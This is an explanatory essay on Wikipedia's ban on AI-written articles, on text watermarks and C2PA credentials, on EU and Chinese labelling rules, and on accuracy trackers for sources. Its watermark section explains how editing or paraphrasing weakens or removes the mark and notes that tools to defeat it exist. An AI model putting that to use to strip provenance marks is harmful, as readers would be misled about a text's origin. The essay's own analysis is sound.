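Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still allows two uses. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use models to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. The guideline warns that even refinements can change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it. The German-language edition had adopted its own ban a month earlier with a majority of almost two thirds, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may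 only assist*.

The March rule passed by 40 votes to 2, according to Information Age, though that is very few voters for one of the world's most widely read websites. Its supporters were mainly worried about the workload. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes volunteers overwhelmed by reports about language models. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an AI agent can run around the clock and disrupt the site on a scale no human editor could match. A suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles that month.

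The volume of generated text is a better argument for the ban than its inaccuracy alone. Editors could correct a model's mistakes as they correct people's if mistakes were the only problem, but a model writes an article in seconds, and checking each claim against its source can take a volunteer an hour. Without a ban, one careless contributor can use up the time of many volunteers. The ban lets editors remove generated text without first refuting it line by line.

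The rule is crude for the same reason, since an editor who generates a paragraph and then checks every source and claim breaks it just as one who checks nothing does. The careful editor now has a reason to hide the use of AI, whereas a disclosure rule would at least let an honest person admit it. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about the site, by contrast told Adair that the guideline isn't strict enough. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales also opposes letting AI edit articles directly. In June 2026 he said that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

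Enforcement could easily have punished innocent people, just as readers wrongly distrusted Airbnb hosts who wrote stiffly. Under the guideline, style alone does not justify a sanction, because some editors naturally write like a language model. Editors should also check whether the text follows the content policies and look at what else the person who wrote it has done recently, which they can see in the public record.

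How well the ban works is uncertain. The warning about pasted text, for example, catches only people who leave a chatbot's hidden data in place. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped to write about 5% of 3,000 new English-language articles from August 2024. A similar estimate for late 2026 would show whether generated articles had become rarer, although it would leave out any that the detector missed.

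Readership is not a reliable measure of whether the public values the rule. Wikipedia lost 8% of its visitors in 2025, before the ban, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, attributed the fall to generative AI and social media. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may still trust Wikipedia more but not need to open it. Barkeep49 told Adair that his greater hope was for readers to understand the advantages of an encyclopedia written by people, though most have probably never seen the page that states the rule.

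## Marks of origin and disclosure rules now in use

Wikipedia's volunteers have to read a suspicious article closely and check its sources before they can remove it with confidence. Their work would be easier if AI models left a mark in everything they wrote. Since August 2026, European Union law has required AI companies to add such marks. If readers could use these marks to tell generated text from other text, they would no longer have to judge both kinds by their average reliability.

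Marks could help readers even if they missed some generated text. In the earlier invented example, checked text is right 95% of the time and unchecked generated text 70% of the time. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 articles are checked, the other 500 are generated and unchecked, and marks identify 60% of the generated ones. The 700 unmarked articles would then include 200 generated ones, and their average accuracy would be about 88%, compared with 82.5% for all 1,000. If marks identified three quarters of the generated articles, the average would reach 90%, and a reader who needs to be 90% sure could rely on unmarked articles. But people who want to deceive are the most likely to remove marks. If the remaining 125 generated articles all came from such people and were right only half the time, the average would be 86%, which is too low for that reader.

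### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather in which "overcast" and "grey" would fit equally well. A model normally uses a random number to make such choices. A watermarked model instead uses a number calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words, and anyone with the key can repeat the calculation later.

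In a simplified version, the key and the previous four words split the vocabulary into two random halves, and the model favours the words in one half. The split changes at every word, so "grey" may be favoured in one sentence and not in the next. When the model has two equally good words and only one is favoured, it picks that one. Otherwise it picks at random. At least one of the two is favoured 75% of the time, so the model picks a favoured word that often in these cases. Someone writing without the key uses favoured words half the time by chance.

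To test a text, someone with the key counts its favoured words. If the model had a free choice for one word in five, the expected share is

0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%.

A result of 55% is more convincing in a longer text. In n words written without the key, the count usually falls within √n of n/2. For 1,000 words, that range is about 468 to 532, so a count of 550 is strong evidence of the watermark. For 200 words, the range is 86 to 114, so a count of 110 could easily occur by chance.

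| Text tested | Favoured words expected | Chance of at least as many without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 200 generated words | 110 | 9% |
| 1,000 generated words | 550 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 generated words, one in ten later replaced | 530 | 3% |
| 1,000 generated words, with a free choice for only one in 20 | 513 | 21% |

Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed. Replacing a word also changes the detector's calculation for the next four, so replacing one word in ten at random leaves only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the results intact. The text would then have to be nearly three times as long to give the same confidence. A paraphrase that replaces every word removes the watermark.

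The last row of the table applies to text that has to be exact. Only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so there is no choice of words in which to embed the watermark. Most computer code also leaves little choice.

Claude, Anthropic's model, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. It is more elaborate than the example and gets more evidence from each choice, but it has the same weaknesses. It doesn't have to make any word more common, because each candidate is favoured as often as its rivals. According to Anthropic, when Google added the watermark to some of its Gemini model's answers, users rated those answers no differently from the others.

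Unlike detectors that look for typical AI phrasing, a watermark test is no more likely to flag people who write stiffly or in a second language, because the key favours words at random. But each company's key detects only text from that company's models, so a thorough check would need many keys. If each of ten tests wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts, about 1% would fail at least one.

### Anthropic's watermark in practice

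Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. The company applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to Europe. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for 19 models, including some released long before the European law applied. Six of the older models may not watermark text reliably if a user changes certain settings, such as how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one.

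A detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the article or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a human text may test positive even if Claude only proofread it, though Anthropic expects that a few corrections will often be too little to detect. Translation is a harder case for honest authors because Claude chooses every word. An author who carefully researches an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English gets the same mark as someone who had Claude write the whole article from a one-line request.

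Most readers cannot check for the mark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to selected companies and to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. One reason to limit access is that anyone who could test a text freely could also keep editing it until the mark disappeared. But a mark that readers can't see does nothing by itself to stop pooling. It can help them only if a newspaper, search engine or social network runs the test and tells them the result.

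The absence of a mark is even less informative. The text may be too short or too heavily edited, or it may come from a model that doesn't use watermarks. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers control the software that picks each word, so they can leave the watermark out. Tools for defeating the new marks appeared within hours, according to InfoQ (2026).

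### Signed credentials for files

When Claude creates an image or another supported type of file, it attaches a content credential, a signed note about the file's origin. The note follows an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. The signing software calculates a short code from the file's contents, then uses a private key to sign both the code and a statement such as "made with Claude". Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since.

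A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made a particular statement about an exact file. It doesn't prove that the statement is true or that the file's contents are accurate. A newspaper could validly sign an article full of invented quotations. The signature would still be useful, because the newspaper could not later deny publishing the article, and a forger could not pass off a different article as the newspaper's.

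A signed document's credential is attached to the file rather than to the words, so it is kept when someone forwards the whole file but lost when someone pastes a paragraph into an email. Images lose theirs just as easily, through a screenshot or a change of format. A reader who doubts a paragraph quoted from a newspaper will therefore usually do better to find it on the newspaper's own website, which has long offered much the same assurance without new technology.

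### The rules in Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect. People who publish with these systems must label deepfakes. They must also put a visible label on generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

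Both duties began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems that were already on the market, so the marking duty now applies in full. The delays until 2027 and 2028 concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that are safety components of products. Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

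| Rule | Who has to act | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU: detectable mark in the output of new AI systems | AI companies | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: detectable mark in the output of older AI systems | AI companies | 2 December 2026 |
| EU: visible label on unreviewed generated text about public matters | Publishers | 2 August 2026 |
| China: visible and hidden labels | AI companies, platforms and users | 1 September 2025 |

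The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how companies can meet these duties. It generally calls for both a signed credential and a watermark, but allows a watermark alone for plain text, which cannot carry a credential. Under the code, companies have to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. They may restrict the detector to verified experts for now, because results for text are less reliable and could mislead the public.

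According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission's guidelines exempt translations, computer code and short outputs from the duty to mark. Anthropic's watermark goes further than the law requires because it also applies to translations.

The exception for reviewed articles matters more for trust. On a European news site that follows the law, an unlabelled article about politics or health may still be AI-generated, but somebody should have reviewed it and accepted responsibility for it. That is more useful to a reader than knowing whether a person or AI wrote it. The exception also spares careful publishers the disclosure penalty. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines require a substantive review, and any significant change by AI after the editor's approval cancels the exception.

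Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the review took place. Under the code, publishers should name whoever has editorial responsibility and describe their procedures, but they don't have to document the review of each article. Established media companies can rely on their existing procedures. A careless publisher could therefore claim the exception. CNET made a similar claim, saying that editors checked its generated articles, until someone found the errors.

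China's labelling rules put more of the work on platforms. Chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice to generated text, and providers must put a hidden label in the data of generated files. Social networks and other platforms check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell readers that the content is generated. If there is no hidden label but the user says the content is generated, the platform marks it as possibly generated. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected generated content. Users can ask an AI company for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves, and the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

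The Chinese system is better suited to pooling in one respect, because ordinary readers see its labels. Its weak point is the "suspected" label, which a platform can attach to honest work when a detector makes a mistake. People can also easily delete the visible notice from copied text, although the rules forbid it.

Counting the companies that have promised to follow the EU's rules is easier than establishing how well companies comply. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories to the code by the end of July 2026, around half of them small and new companies. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, and it doesn't show how much text carries a mark that survives editing.

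In user tests of label icons for the EU, people noticed all the designs, and versions with a word such as "modified" were clearer than a symbol alone. People probably pay less attention when reading normally than in a test. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 24% remembered seeing a label on AI-made content in the past week.

### Honest authors without a signature

Careful authors could also try to stand out by signing their work. Suppose that only careful authors signed, that readers knew this, and that 300 of the 500 careful authors in the example did so. Readers could rely on the signed articles, which would be right 95% of the time. The unsigned articles would then be 200 careful ones and 500 generated ones, and their average accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 77%. Readers would therefore trust the 200 careful authors who had not signed less than before, even though their work was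 just as good.

Some authors and websites would have good reasons not to sign what they publish. A small website may not have the software, and someone reporting an employer's misconduct may not want a signature that leads back to them. An author could sign under a pseudonym, but a new pseudonym would have no track record.

The example also overstates the value of signatures, because careless publishers can sign too. Signing is easy for everyone, so a signature is a costly signal in Spence's sense only when it ties an article to a name that the author would not want to damage.

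Marks on generated text can also mislead readers about the work of honest authors who use AI and leave the marks in. In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Cable describes drafting an article by hand and having ChatGPT transcribe the notes, suggest copy-edits and criticise the argument. Cable, whose first language is not English, approved each copy-edit and asked a colleague to read the result. A few phrases that readers associate with AI could still make them doubt who wrote it, so Cable deliberately left in some imperfections as a sign of human judgement. A watermark in such an article would correctly show that AI was used but mislead readers about how much care went into the writing.

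Either kind of mark can end pooling only if readers come to trust unmarked text more, and they may not. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling some headlines as AI-generated did not significantly raise ratings of the others. Withholding that extra trust may be sensible while so much generated text goes unmarked. Ferrara points out that watermarks do nothing about material from outside the systems that use them.

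### Tracking accuracy instead of origin

Readers mostly want to know whether a text is right, and its origin is only a clue to that. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes measuring reliability directly. An AI system would collect a public figure's or organisation's past statements and pick out specific claims. It would check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against later events, and promises against what the source did. Readers would see the scores in their browser, with separate ratings for different subjects and a warning for sources that had often been wrong.

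A system that scored sources claim by claim would give a higher score to a generated article that someone had checked than to a careless one written by a person. Wikipedia's list of source ratings is a rough, handmade version of this, and an automated system could cover thousands of sources. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars, which is affordable if many readers use the result.

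Readers now hear about the errors an outlet corrects but not those its rival ignores. A tracker that checked both outlets against the same documents would find the rival's errors too, so honest publishers could benefit most. The tracker could also record how quickly each outlet corrected itself, which would give editors a reason to publish corrections nobody had demanded.

Any score that affects a publisher's income will attract attempts to game it. An outlet that gets 90 of 100 difficult claims right scores 90%, but one that gets 60 right can score 96% by adding 900 statements that nobody could get wrong, such as yesterday's football results. Sources could also delete failed predictions. Forethought suggests tracking deletions and who makes interesting claims, but somebody then has to decide which claims are interesting. A patient fraud could still build up a good score and then use it to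 tell one profitable lie, as some sellers did on eBay.

The tracker could also miss the errors that generated text repeats most often, if the model that scores articles makes the same mistakes as the models that write them. Checking claims against original documents reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model still has to interpret the documents.

Capture is a more serious danger, because whoever controls a widely used tracker can influence which publishers people believe. An owner could favour its business partners, and a government could press for good ratings of its own statistics. On disputed subjects, the choice of reference sources may determine the score before the system checks any claims. Forethought would publish the method and let users choose which sources to trust. This would make a biased owner easier to catch and avoid, but it would also let partisans get ratings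 that agree with them. Unreliable sources would have strong reasons to attack an honest tracker, sue it or set up one that rates them more favourably.

Getting people to use it may be just as hard, since most readers won't install a tool to check what they read. Forethought suggests building the ratings into browsers and social networks, or supplying them to experts whom people already follow. The first option would reach many more readers, but it would give a few large companies the control that makes capture dangerous.

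A tracker also needs a name to attach the record to, so it can do little about websites that keep changing theirs. If it warned readers about every source without a record, it would put honest newcomers at a disadvantage again. But newcomers might earn trust sooner than they do now, because an automated system could check an unknown author's first 50 claims in an afternoon, while readers can take years to discover that the author is reliable.
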